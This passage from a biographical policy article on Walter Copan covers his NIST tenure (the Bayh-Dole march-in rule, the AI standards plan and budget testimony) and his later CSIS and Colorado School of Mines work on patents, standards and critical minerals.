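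The word "exclusively" made the clause weaker than it first appears. *Reduced Scope of March-in Rights Under Bayh Dole Rules Revisions* (2021), published by the firm Mintz, pointed out that the ban covered only cases in which price was the sole reason. An agency might still have argued that a high price left health needs unmet, which is a separate ground in the Act. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) wanted a firmer rule, that price "may not be used as a basis" for march-in. NIST proposed no definition for the government's free licence and only asked for suggestions.

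Comments closed on 5 April 2021, after Joe Biden had become president. NIST received 81,253 submissions, most of them about the price clause, and many opposed it. In July Biden issued an executive order directing NIST to consider dropping the clause. NIST published the final regulation, *Rights to Federally Funded Inventions and Licensing of Government Owned Inventions*, on 24 March 2023. The table compares some of its provisions with those in the draft.

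| Subject | Proposal, January 2021 | Final rule, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Price as a ground for march-in | Agencies may not march in solely because of price | NIST dropped the clause |
| Talks before march-in | Agency holds a full informal consultation with the invention's owner | NIST kept this, with softer wording |
| Time for the agency to decide after the talks | 120 days instead of 60 | NIST kept this |
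| Exclusive licences to government-owned inventions | Agencies need not publish the name of the intended licensee | NIST restored the duty to publish it |
| Repeated provisional (placeholder) patent applications | Each must describe something new | NIST dropped the requirement |
| Statistics on inventions and patents | Agencies report every year | NIST kept this |

The changes that survived were mostly procedural. The longer talks and the extra 60 days make it easier for an owner to avoid march-in, as universities and companies wanted. But Copan's proposal on price, the main issue, failed, and the law remained as unclear as before. Dropping the clause did not make agencies more willing to march in, at least at first. The same week, NIH declined to march in on a cancer drug, the AAMC reported. NIST returned to the subject in December 2023 with a draft framework for march-in decisions.

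Eight of the 15 findings needed changes to the Stevenson-Wydler Act, and NIST sent Congress ten proposals. NIST asked for a limited copyright in federal laboratories' software and for permission to keep information from joint research under a CRADA secret for up to 12 years instead of five. It wanted to raise the cap on a federal inventor's patent royalties from $150,000 a year to $500,000. It also wanted every agency with contractor-run laboratories to be able to use ACT, the contract that Copan had helped to create for the Energy Department. The proposals did not include the leave for scientists who start companies. House Republicans had put many of the changes into a bill in early 2020, but it did not pass, according to SSTI, an association that promotes technology-based economic development.

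### A federal plan for AI standards

In February 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which required NIST to plan how federal agencies should help to develop technical standards for artificial intelligence. NIST released a draft on 2 July, received comments from more than 40 organisations and published the final plan in August. NIST's *Plan Outlines Priorities for Federal Agency Engagement in AI Standards Development* summarised the plan's four recommendations to agencies, which were to improve their knowledge and coordination on AI standards, promote research on how trustworthy AI systems are, expand partnerships with the private sector, and work with other countries.

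NIST staff identified nine areas for standards: concepts and terminology, data and knowledge, human interactions, metrics, networking, performance testing and reporting, safety, risk management, and trustworthiness. They wrote that "serious work on AI-specific standards has only recently begun in earnest" and advised agencies to stay flexible about which standards they adopted in regulation or purchasing. In the draft, they had described four levels of involvement in a standards project, from monitoring it to leading it.

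Copan's public remarks were more general. In a July statement that NIST published with the draft, he said the country should make the most of AI "while ensuring safety, privacy and security". In August he called for standards that were "flexible and inclusive". These remarks show that he supported the plan, but not how much of it he shaped. By 2026 NIST's AI work had grown to include a voluntary AI risk-management framework, published in 2023, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models.

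### Quantum science, security and the budget

Much of what Copan presented to Congress in his first months had begun before he arrived. In *One Year Later*, his written testimony of 30 January 2018, Copan (2018) named quantum science, biology, internet-connected devices, data science and AI as areas for growth. NIST's leaders had started planning for these areas before his nomination. He also reported that scientists from NIST and the University of Maryland had built a quantum simulator from 53 atoms, when earlier ones had used 20 or fewer. Such simulators use controllable atoms to imitate magnetic materials that are hard to model on ordinary computers.

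Two other projects were closer to NIST's traditional work. One, a search for encryption methods that a future quantum computer could not break, produced its first finished standards in 2024. The other was an international plan to redefine four of the seven basic units of measurement, including the kilogram, in terms of constants of nature. Until May 2019 the kilogram was the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. At a House hearing in 2020, Copan chose quantum networks, which would link quantum computers and sensors, as a "grand challenge" for the coming years (Edwards, 2020, *Walter Copan Talks NIST's AI, Quantum Computing Work at House Subcommittee Hearing*).

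He also inherited a problem with security at NIST's two main campuses. The Commerce Department supplied the guards and patrols, while NIST managed the locks, cameras and alarms. The Government Accountability Office had recommended a full review of this split in responsibility. Copan told the Senate he was "ultimately responsible" for security and promised to carry out the review.

He was less direct about money. At the January 2018 hearing, Senator Bill Nelson complained that the administration's budget would cut NIST by 23%, although the committee had earlier backed a 4% increase. Copan did not mention the cut in his written testimony. When Senator Gary Peters asked why the country needed to keep funding MEP, the programme for small manufacturers, Copan praised its results and its help to factories after the recent hurricanes. He neither repeated his promise of a few months earlier to move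 the programme to non-federal funding nor asked Congress to keep funding it.

That June he was still promoting MEP, telling the research universities that it had helped to create or retain more than 100,000 jobs in 2017. The administration tried to end MEP's federal funding in every later budget of his term. Copan left senators to defend the programme's budget, and Congress refused to end the funding each time.

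### Departure and an award

Copan left on 20 January 2021, the day the administration changed. James Olthoff, a NIST physicist, served as acting director until Laurie Locascio took over in April 2022.

The Federal Laboratory Consortium named Copan its Laboratory Director of the Year, in 2020 by some accounts and in 2021 by others. The award is a sign of his standing among people who work in technology transfer, but the consortium was not independent of him, since NIST is its host agency and he had once sat on its advisory council.

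## Policy work and Colorado School of Mines since 2021

In January 2021, the month he left NIST, Copan became a senior adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a non-profit policy institute in Washington. He co-founded its Renewing American Innovation project with Andrei Iancu, who had directed the US Patent and Trademark Office under the same president.

People who write for the project argue that companies will not pay for risky research unless they can rely on their patents, and that American industry should lead the writing of technical standards. They increasingly present both as matters of national security, because China wants to lead in the same technologies. *Protecting Intellectual Property for National Security* (Gupta, Iancu and colleagues, 2025), which Copan wrote with three others, made that case to the second Trump administration. CSIS takes no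 policy positions, so these views are the writers' own.

### Patents inside technical standards

A phone maker cannot follow the 5G standard without using other companies' patented inventions. The owners of these standard-essential patents usually promise to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, but the promise does not set a price. Manufacturers complain of "holdup", in which an owner demands too much money by threatening to have a product banned. Owners complain of "holdout", in which a manufacturer uses the invention without paying and prolongs the negotiations.

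In December 2019, NIST, the Patent Office and the Justice Department had jointly said that owners of such patents could still seek injunctions to stop sales. The Biden administration proposed a replacement in December 2021. Its draft said money would "usually be adequate" compensation, which would have made injunctions rare.

*Comments of Former Administration Officials* (Varney, Delrahim and colleagues, 2022) opposed the draft. Its eight authors, including Copan, had led the three agencies under presidents of both parties. Copan, Iancu and Makan Delrahim, the former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, were defending a policy that their agencies had issued.

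Their main argument was that a manufacturer loses little by waiting if the worst that can happen is an order to pay the fair rate later, and that a rich company can outlast a small inventor in court. They cited German and British rulings against manufacturers that had stalled. They also described how HTC, a Taiwanese phone maker, unsuccessfully sued Ericsson after Ericsson refused to cut its royalty from $2.50 a handset to 10 cents. They wrote that the draft's suggested steps for negotiating in good faith would make matters worse, because a patent owner would have to disclose a lot at the start, while a manufacturer could reply by asking for more information.

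The reasoning about delay is sound, but the officials were too quick to dismiss holdup as unproven. Holdup is harder to observe than delay, because a manufacturer that gives in to a threat signs a confidential licence, while one that stalls may end up before a judge who describes its conduct in public. American courts had also seen at least one extreme demand. In 2013 a federal judge in Seattle set a royalty of about $1.8 million a year for Motorola patents, after Motorola had asked for terms that Microsoft said would cost it over $4 billion a year. Some of the research the officials cited against holdup was by Kirti Gupta, chief economist at Qualcomm, which earns much of its profit from licensing such patents.

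In June 2022 the three agencies withdrew the 2019 policy, which Copan had issued, without adopting the draft he had helped to oppose. This left the courts to decide each case.

### China and the standards bodies

That same month Copan and Gupta set out their wider case in CSIS's *Renewing U.S. Leadership in Standards*. They warned that China was sending more delegates to standards bodies, seeking leadership posts in them and starting some projects without foreign firms. They cited a tenfold rise since 2000 in Chinese delegates to 3GPP, the body that writes mobile-phone standards. But 3GPP was only two years old in 2000 and Chinese firms then had only a small role in the industry, so large growth was likely. The number of delegates also doesn't show whose technology the body adopts.

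They wanted Congress to direct NIST to tie standards policy more closely to research spending, and the government to revive an interagency committee on standards. They also wanted more money for standards education, on which NIST spent only about $400,000 a year. CSIS's *The United States Needs a National Standards Strategy* similarly argued for investment in research, manufacturing and skilled workers. The White House published a national strategy for standards in critical technologies in May 2023.

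Copan has written little on AI standards. In the 2022 commentary, he and Gupta mentioned AI alongside 5G as a field in which China wanted to set the rules, and cited a national commission's advice that the United States keep its lead. They made no proposals of their own about what AI standards should cover or how to test AI systems.

### Columns against march-in over price

Copan has written far more about march-in rights. In *America's goose that lays the golden eggs*, Copan (2021) urged policymakers to protect the Bayh-Dole Act and praised NIST's proposed rule against using march-in rights on the basis of price. He called it "a proposed rule from NIST" and did not say that he was director when NIST proposed it, although a note under the column gave his former job.

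By April 2022 the Biden administration was considering a request from campaigners to march in on Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that began in a federally funded university laboratory. In *Removing Patent Rights to Lower Drug Costs Is a Dangerous Precedent*, Copan (2022) warned that granting the request could destroy the legal basis for research partnerships between government and business. NIH refused in March 2023 because the drug was widely available and the agency doubted that marching in would lower the price before the patents ran out.

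Copan made his fullest argument in a July 2023 letter, written in a personal capacity and included in NIH's *Compiled Written Public Comments* (2023). He pointed out that the Bayh-Dole Act covers every kind of technology, so a precedent set for a drug would also apply to inventions funded by NIST or the Energy Department. He also cited NIH's requirement, introduced in 1989, that products from its CRADAs and some exclusive licences be sold at "reasonable" prices. He wrote that partnerships "collapsed", then surged after NIH dropped the clause in 1995.

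This is better evidence than most in the debate, but "collapsed" is too strong. According to figures that another group gave NIH, the agency signed 42 CRADAs in 1989 and an average of 32 a year over the next six years, a fall of about a quarter. The number rose to about 90 in 1996 and more than 160 in 1997, partly because NIH introduced a simpler agreement for sharing research materials in 1996. The clause probably did put companies off, as NIH's director concluded at the time, but the effect was smaller than the numbers suggest.

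Copan also cites the government's licensing record before the Act, when it had licensed fewer than 5% of the roughly 30,000 patents it owned in 1980. The comparison is misleading because, as the law professor Rebecca Eisenberg pointed out in 1996, most of those patents came from defence research, and the contractors had often been free to keep them but had not wanted them. It is unsurprising that few other companies wanted them.

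### The December 2023 draft framework

On 7 December 2023 NIST, now under Laurie Locascio, announced draft guidance to help agencies decide when to march in. An agency would ask whether the Bayh-Dole Act covered the invention, whether one of the Act's four grounds applied, and whether marching in would serve the Act's purposes. In answering these questions, it could consider whether the price was reasonable, whereas Copan's 2021 proposal would have kept agencies from marching in on price alone.

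In *Collateral Damage*, a newspaper column, Copan called on the Biden administration to scrap the march-in proposal. He argued that officials would be able to relicense a successful product whenever they "arbitrarily" decided that it cost too much, and that investors would therefore abandon federally funded inventions. He also joined three other former NIST directors, two former commerce secretaries and three former heads of the Patent Office in a letter to President Biden. They wrote that no administration of either party had ever believed it could relicense patents on the basis of price, according to the Council for Innovation Promotion's *Former Commerce Department Leaders Urge Biden to Withdraw March-In Proposal* (2024). The council, which campaigns for stronger patents, organised the letter.

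Some opponents overstated what the draft would do. Abbott, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Comment by 22 Scholars and Former Officials on Bayh Dole Guidance Framework*, quoted it as providing that "march-in is warranted" if a price is unreasonable. Iancu signed that comment, but Copan did not. *March-Right-on-In Rights?* (2024), a Truth on the Market article also critical of the draft, quotes the passage more fully, and the wording is much milder: agencies "may need to further assess whether march-in is warranted". Copan's own description of the law was incomplete. His letter to NIH described march-in as a remedy when licensees fail to bring an invention to market, but omitted the separate ground of unmet health and safety needs.

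The critics had a stronger case when they argued that the policy might achieve little. The AAMC, which represents medical schools, had told NIH that march-in could affect only drugs that depend on university patents and have no other important patents blocking competitors. Many expensive drugs fall outside that group. This limit is in tension with Copan's prediction of ruin for every high-tech industry but does not contradict it. A company licensing an early invention cannot know whether the invention will become one of the few successes that attract a march-in request, so even a small risk could reduce how much the company is willing to invest.

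Defenders of the draft based their case on the public's contribution to the cost of research. Senator Warren's office (2024) released a letter in May urging the Commerce Department to strengthen and finish the framework, so that the government could act when companies charge "exorbitant prices" for products taxpayers helped to develop. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, also backed NIST's "expansive and flexible approach". In comments to NIH in July 2023, before the draft appeared, Patients for Affordable Drugs had argued for access on the grounds that "drugs don't work if people can't afford them."

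The legal footing became less certain in June 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Senator Warren's office replied in a later letter that Congress can still give agencies discretion to fill in a law's details. The ruling mentions "reasonable" as a word that can give an agency that discretion, and the Bayh-Dole Act refers to "reasonable terms". That helps the defenders but does not settle the old dispute over whether those terms include the price.

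NIST had not finished the framework when Biden left office in January 2025 and appears not to have adopted it since. Agencies can still consider price if they read the Act that way, but they have no agreed guidance to do so.

### Research and technology transfer at Mines

On 6 July 2021 Copan became vice president for research and technology transfer at Colorado School of Mines, a public engineering university in Golden. He succeeded Stefanie Tompkins, who had left to direct the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. Copan already knew the university from joint projects during his time at NREL, which is also in Golden.

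The job put him on the university's side of the kind of deals he had once negotiated for federal laboratories. According to Colorado School of Mines, he was to oversee all research and technology transfer, build partnerships with companies and government laboratories, and support start-ups by staff and students. Offices of this kind help researchers win grants and contracts, make sure they follow funders' rules, and decide which inventions to patent and license.

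His performance is difficult to judge because the university's announcements about him give no annual totals for research funding, patents, licences or new companies. By December 2025 Mines described itself as an R1 university, the top category in the Carnegie classification. Under the 2025 rules, that requires at least $50 million in research spending and 70 research doctorates a year, but it doesn't show how fast a university's research has grown. Mines' president was already calling its research "rapidly growing" when he announced Copan's appointment, so any later increase would be partly due to Tompkins and the faculty who won the grants.

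### Testimony on science and mining

In February 2025, Copan told the House science committee that the country needed a "bold new national strategy" for science and technology, with closer coordination between agencies and more partnerships with business, according to Colorado School of Mines.

On 3 December 2025 Copan testified on mining technology before the House Natural Resources Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations. The Democratic minority had invited him, although he had served in the first Trump administration. The other three witnesses came from the companies Momentum Technologies, SLB New Energy and Terra AI, which makes software for mineral exploration.

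The hearing concerned critical minerals, which manufacturers need for batteries, electronics and weapons. Lane, Erickson and Kouns (2025) wrote in *Oversight Hearing on "Unleashing American Energy Dominance and Exploring New Frontiers"*, a briefing for Republican members, that the United States imported more than half its supply of 29 of the 50 minerals on the government's list, and all its supply of 12 more. They blamed slow permits and regulation for much of the problem.

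Copan asked for a coordinated national strategy on minerals and materials to direct federal money to the most useful technologies and deposits, according to Colorado School of Mines' *Copan testifies before U.S. House committee on mineral and mining innovation*. He also called for a "new national compact on natural resources" that would bring together innovation, the workforce, the environment and national security. He drew on research at Mines into recovering critical minerals from the by-products of existing mines. Ore dug for copper or zinc often contains small amounts of other metals, which companies discard because extracting them costs more than they would sell for. Recovering them could increase supply without new mines, but only if better technology or public support makes extraction profitable.

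AI and robotics were among the hearing's main subjects, but the university did not report any comments by Copan on either. Most of the claims about AI came from Lane and colleagues, who wrote that it could speed up exploration, help driverless vehicles respond to changing conditions in a mine, and sort ore from waste in X-ray images. They took much of their exploration material from the website of Terra AI, whose head of growth was a witness at the hearing.

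Copan left the Mines post within the next eight months. On 21 July 2026, he testified to a Senate subcommittee about standards and competition with China. *Testimony of Dr. Walter G. Copan* (Copan, 2026) lists him as vice president "Emeritus", an honorary title for someone who has stepped down. His CSIS biography still called him the serving vice president, but the testimony is more recent than anything else listed there. As of December 2026, his last known positions are therefore vice president emeritus at Mines and senior adviser at CSIS.
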